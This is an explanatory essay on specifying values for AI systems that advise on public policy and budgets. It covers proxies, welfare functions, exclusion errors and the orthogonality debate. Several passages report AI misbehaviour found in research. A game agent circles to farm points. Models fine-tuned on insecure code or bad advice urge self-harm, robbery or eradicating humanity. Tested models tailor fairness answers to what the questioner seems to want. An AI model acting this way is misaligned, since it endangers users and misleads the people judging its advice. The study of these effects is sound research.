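# Value specification for AI systems that advise on public policy and resource allocation

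## What it means to give a policy adviser values

Governments have long used formulas to decide who gets public housing, cash or care. In the past few years, officials have also begun to ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, such questions. Either can serve as a policy adviser, meaning a system that recommends public rules or spending to a person or body that may accept or reject the recommendation. Value specification means deciding what goals such a system should have, whose interests count, and which outcomes are unacceptable. It is part of alignment, the wider effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

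Public officials already use AI systems for this kind of work. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had helped draft a $5.6 billion budget for San Jose, California. The city's mayor said that a person still has to check the output.

Suppose a city has $10 million for housing and asks a language model how to split it between two programmes. Rent help costs $25,000 for each household it keeps from losing its home, and a supported flat for someone already living on the street costs $30,000 a year. The model recommends spending everything on rent help, because that would reach 400 households and the flats would reach only 333 people. The arithmetic is correct, but the recommendation depends on choices that nobody at the city necessarily made. It gives a household at risk the same weight as a person who has slept outside for years,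 takes no account of how badly off each person is, is based on only one year, and leaves everyone on the street with nothing.

The objective is the quantity or standard the system uses to rank options, in this case households helped per dollar. The city could keep that objective and add a floor, a minimum that every person or group must receive, whatever the total. Suppose the council insists on 100 flats. These cost $3 million, and the remaining $7 million keeps 280 households in their homes, so the city helps 380 households instead of 400. The council has to judge whether the flats are worth helping 20 fewer households, since better forecasts would only make the size of that difference clearer.

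### Where values enter

Choosing an algorithm's objective is a value judgment, though it can easily be mistaken for a technical setting. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on algorithms that ration resources such as hospital care, donor organs and housing, and found conflicting goals: serve the most vulnerable, serve those with the best prospects afterwards, serve those who would gain most, shorten the average wait, and cut costs. A very sick patient whom an operation would barely help would come first if the goal were to serve the most vulnerable, but last if it were to serve those who would gain most. Vulnerability was the most common criterion for ranking people in papers on healthcare and disasters, while outcome was the most common in papers on transplants. Only about a third of the 75 papers considered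 ethics when choosing the goal.

Even a well-chosen objective has to be measured, usually through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the programme is meant to address, such as past medical cost for medical need. The city in the example cannot see which households are about to lose their homes, so it might count eviction filings. That count misses a family that moves out the week before the landlord goes to court. Proxies also become less reliable the harder a system optimises for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program that learned to maximise its score in a racing game by going round in circles collecting points, without ever finishing the race.

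Training itself brings values into a language model. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a guide for policymakers, describes three stages. The model first learns to predict words in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks. Finally, they adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements, either through preference learning (training on people's choices between answers) or with a document of written principles. Many commercial models are trained on text from a small number of languages and countries, and whatever is missing from that text will be largely missing from their output. A more capable model does not necessarily have better aims. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined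 with almost any final goal.

A prompt can supply some of what training left out if its writer knows what is missing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany. In each request, they told the model that it was a public policy expert, gave it the total ($390 billion for Spain, $1.2 trillion for Germany) and listed the country's main problems, which directed its attention before it answered. Spain's list included youth unemployment, housing, ageing, long-term care, regional inequality and rural depopulation, but did not mention migrants. Germany's included the integration of more than two million refugees.

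The researchers also fixed the spending options. Models had to divide the money among twelve areas with 72 sub-categories, in percentages that added up to 100. Disability is not one of the twelve areas, although it accounts for 6% to 8% of European social spending according to the same paper, so any money for it had to go under another heading. Models also couldn't answer that the budget was too small, or that changing the law would do more than funding any of the 72 sub-categories. A fixed list suits an experiment because it makes the answers comparable, but a finance ministry that used the same format would be making policy by choosing the options.

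The last person to consider is the official who takes the advice. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked for a local version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member praised the work without knowing who had done it. Most of the text came from ChatGPT, including the standards for water and noise. How much noise a neighbour should have to bear is a value judgement, and in Kingsland that judgement became law although no one on the council had clearly made it. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for every decision to which a model contributes. That is a good rule, but the named person can answer properly only for the choices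 they noticed.

### Rules on paper and priorities by inference

Older advisers are easier to inspect. In Los Angeles, homeless people answer a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which gives them a score from 0 to 17. For years the city's housing queue followed that score, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). The rule was unfair because White clients tended to score higher than others and the score measured vulnerability poorly. But a critic can read the scoring sheet, find the question that causes the problem and demand a change.

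A language model has no scoring sheet that shows how it sets priorities. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave models questionnaires that households in St. Louis had filled in, and repeatedly asked which of two households should get the scarcer and more intensive kind of housing. They combined the answers into a full ranking, then inferred the model's priorities by fitting a statistical model that predicted each household's rank from its questionnaire and examining the weights. The weights changed between runs. For one model, living in a car raised a family's priority in one ranking and lowered it in another. The researchers used small models from 2024 because the data could not leave their own computers. Current models may well be steadier, but their priorities still have to be inferred from their answers.

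When an official asks a chatbot what it cares about, the answer may be a poor guide to how it will split a budget. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews studies in which the values that models expressed depended on the wording of the prompt and the design of the test.

Scoring sheets don't fully determine who gets help, because caseworkers usually have discretion. Pokharel and colleagues found that in St. Louis the VI-SPDAT score partly predicted which single adults received intensive housing help, but for families and young people it predicted barely better than chance. They also cite earlier work in which caseworkers, before any formula governed assignments, sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that gained more from the intensive service.

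### The operator and everyone else

So far "the city" has stood for whoever decides. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on other people. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

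Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias. The program relies on names, addresses and schools instead, and reproduces the bias. Ted did not get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does exactly what Mark asked but harms society.

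Direct alignment can fail at three steps: the operator has to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. Social alignment involves the same steps, but the first is much harder because the goal has to come from many people who disagree.

An AI that advises on public policy needs to serve both the department that operates it and society as a whole. For example, an adviser to a housing department that wants a shorter waiting list might recommend removing anyone who fails to answer one letter. The list would shrink and the department would be satisfied, but people with no fixed address would lose their places. Even if a government speaks for society, serving the department is enough only where its targets match the public's interests. The two can differ because departments have budgets to defend and answer mainly to people who vote. An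 adviser that overrides an elected council for the good of society is no better. Korinek and Balwit point out that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator once their idea of what society wants differs from what it does want.

In theory, we could work out what society wants with a welfare function, a formula that combines the benefits to many people into one score and so ranks every policy. In practice, majority votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings avoids this kind of trouble in general, unless one person decides. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on whether B is better than C, and a socially aligned system never goes against the rankings people agree on. In the housing case,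 nearly everyone would accept that no one should freeze while shelter beds stand empty, but they will not agree on whether rent help is better than new flats. An adviser can treat the first judgment as fixed and return the second to the council with the costs of each option.

Most existing norms apply to the operator of an AI system, who is responsible for it. Korinek and Balwit argue that norms should increasingly apply to AI systems themselves as well, partly because some operators will ignore the rules and partly because well-meaning operators make mistakes. They add that it is easier to check an algorithm for bias than to check a group of loan officers.

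### What the adviser should follow

An adviser that simply obeys instructions will also follow badly worded ones. If told to reduce the number of people sleeping in the city centre, it could recommend busing them to the next town. Following the intention behind the instruction helps, though Gabriel notes that intentions can themselves be misinformed or unethical.

It could instead follow people's preferences, as expressed in surveys or revealed by their choices. This takes account of the residents as well as the mayor, but preferences are an unreliable guide to what people need. Some are about other people, like the neighbours' wish to have no shelter on their street. And people who have long been deprived learn to ask for little, so taking their preferences at face value builds that deprivation into the policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a sensible way to use preferences.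 It argues that people construct them out of values, norms and reasons, which makes them good evidence of those things but a poor final target.

Informed preferences are the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Relying on them removes plain mistakes, but no one can observe them, so someone has to guess what they are, and a well-informed person can still wish others harm. Interests are a firmer basis, because people widely agree that health, security, food, shelter and education make a life go better, whatever the person asks for. But interests alone don't determine how to trade one person's against another's, or whether future residents count.

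An AI policy adviser could also take its values from the law. Rights and statutes record what a society has agreed on, and courts enforce them. However, the law lags behind technology. Tight limits on mass surveillance were hardly needed when surveillance took so much labour that governments kept it for a few serious suspects, but AI has greatly reduced the labour required. Officials also often consult a policy adviser about changing the law, which makes existing law harder to use as a guide.

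None of these works alone. Gabriel favours principles that combine them and let the person in charge direct the system within fixed constraints. A public adviser would then follow the council's instructions as the council intended them, while obeying the law and meeting any minimum standards the council has set. It would treat people's preferences and interests as evidence of how a policy would affect them.

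### How people get left out

Welfare administrators call it an exclusion error when a programme denies help to someone covered by its stated aim, and an inclusion error when it helps someone who is not. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, uses a thought experiment to show how the two are connected when money is short. Suppose 1,000 households are poor and the budget covers 600. Even perfect selection leaves 400 poor households without help. If 100 places go to households that are not poor, 500 poor households go without.

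The two errors need not carry equal weight. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) notes that human rights frameworks put very heavy weight on eliminating exclusion errors. Counting exclusion errors takes some care. *Revisiting Targeting* points out that a family that lost its income last week and has not yet applied will appear in a survey as poor and without help, although nobody refused it anything. The World Food Programme (WFP) separates design errors, where the criteria miss vulnerable people, from implementation errors, where staff apply the criteria wrongly.

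A policy is exclusionary, rather than just prone to such errors, when its wording or effect shuts a group out of a benefit for no reason that follows from the programme's aims. An old-age pension that turns away thirty-year-olds is not exclusionary, because it is meant for older people. A housing scheme open to everyone in need may well be exclusionary if it takes applications only online.

A policy adviser can arrive at such a policy in three ways. The first is that its objective gives a group little weight. In the $10 million example, the people on the street cost more to help, so a system that maximizes households helped per dollar will put them last even if its data about them are perfect. Only a different objective or a guaranteed minimum for them will change that.

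Sometimes a system overlooks people because they are missing from its data, even if its objective gives them full weight. Eviction filings, for example, don't record a lodger without a lease or a teenager sleeping on a friend's sofa. Adjusting the weights doesn't help in these cases, so someone has to go and find the people the records leave out.

Sometimes nobody proposes the option that would have served the group. The city's model compared rent help with supported flats. A number of disabled residents may instead have needed a grant to make their present homes step-free, but neither the prompt nor the model's answer included one. This is probably the hardest failure to catch, because reviewers naturally check the options in front of them, and a count of exclusion errors covers only programmes that exist. Fourie and colleagues advise officials to ask at every stage who or what the model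 is likely to have under-represented, and to bring in information from outside it. In the housing case, that could simply mean asking disabled residents what they need before anyone writes the prompt.

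## Whether a capable system can lack moral aims

The orthogonality thesis is the main reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI adviser would notice that its housing plan for a council gives nothing to people living on the street, see that this is wrong, and change the plan. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. On his account, a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

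Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A highly intelligent agent in this sense is good at achieving its goals, whether or not they are worth achieving. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to the council's adviser, since housing as many people as possible per dollar is a simple goal that has nothing to do with the adviser's own intelligence.

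Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided the goal is not impossibly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He supports it by setting out what someone who denies it has to believe. If the goal is the lowest cost per case, for example, they must believe that no capable system could ever have it. A rich society that badly wanted to build such a system would have to fail even with a million years to try, and no course of rewards and penalties could train one. A society of people could not pursue the goal effectively either, which is hard to believe because ordinary departments full of clever people pursue it every year. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could actually build, though he thinks they make it more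 likely. He draws the modest lesson that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers have to work at putting them in.

### Whether knowing what is right is enough

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On his view, a councillor's belief that a shelter would save lives will lead them to vote for it only if they also want to save lives. If Hume was right, an adviser could learn every moral truth and be no more inclined to act on them.

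Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, lays out the objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that follows if they are right. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals and give the agent a motive to avoid them. So the more intelligent the agent, the less likely it is to have a forbidden goal.

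Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate. An agent might be motivated by its moral beliefs but always have a stronger desire that overrides them. An agent might also be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. Or someone might build a system that has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

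None of these satisfies Danaher. He thinks that a moral belief, if it motivates at all, should motivate strongly, because giving a decisive reason is part of what makes it a moral belief. He finds it odd to call an agent intelligent if its beliefs are inaccurate. He also points out, correctly, that the alien system merely restates the thesis, since the question is whether anyone could build it. But the overriding desire is a better reply than he allows. Many people sincerely believe that they should give more to charity, feel some discomfort about it, and spend the money on a holiday. If moral beliefs move people that weakly, it is hard to see why they would have to be decisive in a machine.

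Danaher also objects to Bostrom's definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom replies that the man may still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent. Danaher calls this reply a "dubious definitional game". The dispute is partly about definition, but Bostrom chose the narrow meaning to predict what systems will do, and it is the useful one for that purpose. A city buying an AI adviser will check whether it forecasts evictions well and adds up costs correctly, and an adviser could pass both checks without having good aims.

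Critics in online forums have since offered a version of the objection that fits policy advisers well. They argue that an adviser has to predict how people will react, and people act partly on their moral beliefs, so a good adviser must understand morality. They add that whoever understands morality will follow it. An adviser plausibly does need to understand people's moral beliefs. But it can predict that residents will protest against closing a shelter, and explain why they find it unjust, without giving their reasons any weight in its ranking, much as campaign consultants do with voters.

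### Intelligence in two senses

The argument that AI threatens human existence usually combines the orthogonality thesis with a claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape control, a system would need general intelligence, a greater degree of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Their example is a vastly improved program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such systems suppose that the program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning,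 and Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider anything a person can. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's happiness, and still have no reason to refrain. An agent that reflects on its goals must judge them by some standard, and that standard is its present goal. If a machine built to make paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and will normally keep the goal it has.

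Häggström says reflection would correct the machine only if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it, but he admits that his reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, while the Tall Order implies that an intelligent agent would not keep a bad one. *Against Coercion* (2026) offers a recent version of the hopeful view, in which a future AI will adopt the objective values, whether or not its designers want it to, if moral realism is true and the AI is a genuine moral agent. Both are big assumptions, and a city cannot check either before it signs a contract.

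The dispute matters much less for policy advice than for arguments about human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they warn that highly capable systems of that kind could do a lot of damage if people design or use them badly. A program that ranks housing applications can do harm even under human control if it is good at ranking but has the wrong objective, and both sides agree that this can happen.

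### Values learned along with language

A newer objection is that two separate axes do not describe the AI systems people actually use. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from animals, in which knowledge and values evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both predicting poison and rejecting it. Values also direct an animal's attention. Without them, Heylighen argues, an agent would have to examine every possible consequence of every possible action, which no computer could do. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available at each of some 60 turns, there are more sequences of moves than particles in the universe.

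Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing what people find relevant, and absorb people's values in the process. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will practically never add "OK", and one asked to design a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

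Heylighen is probably right about how language models behave by default, but it is less clear that this protects the people a policy leaves out. Hardly any writing supports sacrificing people to a goal like making paperclips, but much respectable writing favours cutting the cost per case, and some of it treats homeless people as a nuisance. A model that absorbs values from text will absorb those too. Heylighen's point about endless consequences is also weaker when an adviser only ranks a short list. Comparing 72 budget lines by cost requires little sense of what is relevant, because whoever wrote the list has already decided that. Heylighen thinks models still need guardrails, since a model trying to help its user may unintentionally harm other people.

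### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes read it as a forecast. It allows a very capable system to have good aims as readily as bad ones, so good behaviour in one family of systems cannot refute it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test built from decisions in science fiction, nevertheless takes the good behaviour of language models as evidence against the thesis.

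The thesis also does not imply that capable systems will probably have bad aims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as the more modest claim that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility. Giving a superintelligent system a goal that respects people might still be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

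How likely a capable system is to have good aims depends on how developers train it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models consistently show high moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. An adviser told to reduce rough sleeping is therefore unlikely to suggest anything monstrous. The paper also accepts that a system's goals may carry over imperfectly to new situations. Researchers can at least test how closely a model's good behaviour is tied to its abilities by training it a little further and seeing what changes.

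### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the best-known test of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes those examples as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

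*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that a model whose extra training consisted entirely of code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on another 48. The team that tested the model had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and had fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the better estimate. That is still a lot for a model given this kind of training.

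Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that code was not essential. They generated correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, education and personal finance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes harmful training data harder to catch by reading it. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a reasoning model no examples and only rewarded it for wrong answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky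 financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data, as the original model represented both, and found that closer questions tended to get worse answers (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour). The same content had only about half the effect, on average, when they presented it as code instead of advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona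 Features*, found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably produce the effect, while artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Whichever explanation is right, the form of the training data matters.

Not every model is susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear link between size and susceptibility, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so their results don't cover models above 200 billion. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, and they suspect that its unusual design limited what their fine-tuning method could alter.

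After fine-tuning, six of the eight models in their benchmark stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and the other two lost about six points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points, yet its rate of discriminatory answers rose, on average, by a third of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. Fine-tuning also made most of the models less coherent. The share of coherent answers fell by 11 percentage points for Llama and by more than 26 for Qwen3-8B, and the researchers scored misbehaviour only in coherent answers.

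The damage may be avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it began to misbehave. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with only about 200 good examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such quick repairs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they also reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

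In present language models, good values are not simply a by-product of ability. Several models kept most of their skills while their answers became much worse morally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge and values are inseparable in them. Heylighen could fairly reply that the models behaved well until someone trained them on bad examples.

The experiments cannot settle the thesis. Every model in them learned from human writing, so they reveal little about minds built in other ways. They also measure how often models give bad answers, which is not the same as measuring their final goals. A model that gives a malicious answer 6% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise is not much like Bostrom's example of a system whose only final goal is to count grains of sand.

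### An adviser that knows every theory of justice

Suppose the city asks its adviser to explain the main theories of justice. The adviser gives a good account of utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total welfare, and of John Rawls's theory, which gives priority to the worst off. It adds that Rawls's view favours the people living on the street. The city then asks it to rank the two housing programmes, and it puts rent help first because rent help costs $5,000 less per household. Its explanation of the theories may have been accurate, but it still ranked the programmes by cost. A more capable model may not help, since tests of how models divide goods have found that larger models did not match human judgements of fairness any better.

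The cause may be innocent. If the prompt asked for the most households per dollar, the adviser did what the city told it, and someone can rewrite the prompt. The problem is harder to fix if a department has fine-tuned the model on ten years of its own decisions, all made under a tight cost limit. None of the fine-tuning experiments used records like these, and there is no reason to expect such a model to start recommending crimes. But it could well learn to put cost first while still writing equally good essays on justice.

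The city could test whether the adviser gives weight to need by changing one fact at a time and watching the ranking. Asking the adviser whether it cares about the worst off will not reveal this. If the price of a supported flat falls from $30,000 to $24,000, an adviser that ranks by cost will move the flats to the top. If prices stay the same but the people on the street are older and seriously ill, an adviser that gives weight to need should at some point change its recommendation. If the recommendation never changes, however ill they become, the adviser is ranking by cost alone.

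The city would have to repeat the test whenever anyone retrained the model, because a general safety check could miss the change. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code had become noticeably more discriminatory, even though they gave no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight questions most researchers use.

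## What to maximise, for whom, and within what limits

A city that wants its adviser to give weight to need must decide what counts as need, how to compare one person's need with another's, and what no plan may do to anyone. Economists and philosophers worked on these problems long before language models existed. Some of their results are mathematical proofs that certain combinations of aims are impossible.

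### What to count

The simplest thing to count is what people ask for or choose. Many economists treat the satisfaction of preferences as a measure of welfare, on the theory that people are better off when they get more of what they want. But choices are noisy evidence of what people want. Li cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that do not fit standard models of rational preference. Choices also depend on what is available, so a family may stay in a damp flat because it can't afford anything else.

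Hardship distorts preferences predictably by teaching people to ask for little, and philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. Suppose a city asks residents to rate their housing from 0 to 10. A man who has spent eight years in shelters gives his bunk a 6 because it is dry and nobody has robbed him recently. A woman who recently gave up a large house after a divorce gives her rented flat a 4. An adviser that prioritises people with the lowest scores will help her first, even though his housing is worse. Surveying more people would not correct this bias. Asking what each of them would like may not correct it either, since he might ask for a locker and she might ask for a garden.

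Questions about happiness or life satisfaction can give misleading answers for the same reason. Measures of need are based instead on a person's circumstances, such as an illness or the number of nights spent outdoors. Officials usually have to rely on proxies for these circumstances. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, mentions the liver disease severity score used by transplant services and quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long and how well a patient is likely to live.

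The economist Amartya Sen proposed assessing people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Two people with the same resources can have very different capabilities. A wheelchair user in a third-floor flat without a lift is housed according to the housing register, but cannot leave home alone. Sen's approach also takes account of choice. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further. She listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, and argued that governments owe every citizen at least a threshold level of each.

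Capabilities are probably the best guide to who needs help, because they do not fall just because people lower their expectations. But they are expensive to measure, and someone still has to decide which capabilities to include and how much weight to give mobility compared with safety.

### From many people to one score

Suppose the city has a reasonable measure of benefit and is comparing three housing plans. The plans affect three groups of equal size: tenants facing eviction, families in temporary housing, and people living on the street.

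| | Tenants | Families | People on the street | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 245 | 5 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 |

Plan 1 has the largest sum, plan 2 the largest product and plan 3 the largest minimum. Each plan is therefore the best one by some reasonable welfare function, even though the forecasts are undisputed and the arithmetic is correct.

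All three welfare functions belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of people (or equal groups), u_i is the benefit to person i, which must be positive, and p is a number that someone has to choose. The score is calculated by raising every benefit to the power p, taking the average, and raising the result to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum if the population is fixed. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks plans in the same order as the product. As p approaches minus infinity, only the benefit to the worst-off person matters. The lower p is, the more a small benefit to one group lowers the score. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the computer scientist Cyrus Cousins proposed a set of axioms for welfare functions that only weighted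 versions of this formula satisfy.

The council need not agree on an exact value of p. In this example, plan 1 wins if p is above about 0.65, plan 3 wins if it is below about −3.1, and plan 2 wins in between. Two councillors could disagree strongly about how much priority the worst off deserve and still both support plan 2.

The extremes are harder to defend. Maximising the sum could mean giving the third group almost nothing if the other two together gained slightly more than it lost. Maximising the minimum would mean choosing benefits of (6, 6, 6) over (100, 100, 5.9). Researchers who study how to divide goods also use standards outside this family, such as envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and equitability (everyone values their own share equally).

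The same formulas can combine scores for different goals instead of different people. In *Balancing Act* (2024), a language model writes candidate objectives for a system that allocates scarce resources, and each candidate gets a score for every clause in the original request. The paper combines these scores by sum, product or minimum to choose an objective. Choosing by the sum lets a high score on one clause outweigh a low score on another, which choosing by the minimum prevents.

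### Floors and the people they miss

The council could also keep maximising the sum but add a floor. If every group must receive at least 4, plan 1 is ruled out, and plan 2 has the larger sum of the two that remain. A floor is easier to explain to residents than a value of p, and anyone with the figures can check whether a plan meets it. It is also cruder, because a plan that gives a group 3.9 fails while one that gives it 4 passes, and once every group reaches the floor, only the sum matters. A floor of 7 would rule out all three plans, so the council would also need to decide what to do when no plan meets the floor.

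None of this helps a group that is missing from the data. Without the people on the street, the plans' recorded benefits are (10, 10), (7, 7) and (6, 6). Plan 1 now has the largest sum, product and minimum. It also clears the floor, because the lowest recorded benefit is 10, even though the people on the street still get 1. A city that maximised the minimum out of concern for the worst off would therefore choose the plan that is worst for the people on the street.

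Sampling can cause the same problem even if nobody is missing from the register. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, point out that there may be only one worst-off person. If a city of 100,000 surveys 1,000 residents at random, the chance of missing that person is 99%. The average is much easier to estimate from a sample, because no single resident affects it much. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore exclude the minimum from their main results.

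Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose blocking any action that might lead to a "destructive" state of society, meaning one from which even the best later decisions could not restore welfare to an acceptable level. Their method can be applied to actions suggested by any AI system, but it depends on a model that predicts the effects of each action. If the model is poor, the method will block all or nearly all actions. The limit also applies to society's overall score, so it would not necessarily protect a small group, whereas a floor for each group would.

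### Finding out which formula someone uses

Few councillors could name their own p, but it may be possible to infer it from their choices. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering p from a short series of comparisons. The method uses harms instead of benefits, which reverses the scale. At p = 1 a person cares about average harm, and at infinite p they care only about whoever suffers most.

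For example, suppose option A does 4 units of harm to each of two equal groups, while option B does 7 units to one group and none to the other. Someone who cares only about the average will choose B, because its average harm is 3.5 rather than 4. Anyone whose p is above about 1.24 will choose A. If a councillor chooses A, the next question could reduce the harm in option B from 7 to 5. A councillor who now switches to B has a p below about 3.1. The two answers place p between about 1.24 and 3.1, and each further question narrows that range. The method assumes that the person's judgements follow a power mean and that each group's weight is already known.

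Becquey and colleagues tried it on four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The search needed at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25, but the result depended on where it began. In a disaster relief scenario, the search placed all four models close to p = 1 when it started there, and found them more egalitarian when it started from infinity. The researchers suspect that the models tailored their answers to what the first few dilemmas suggested the questioner wanted to hear. They suggest asking some random dilemmas first to weaken the effect.

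The models also differed from one another, with Llama 4 more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 in the disaster scenario. Because the starting point mattered so much, it would not be safe to quote any single p as a model's own view of fairness.

 A city that wants to use the method on its adviser should start from both ends and see whether the answers meet.

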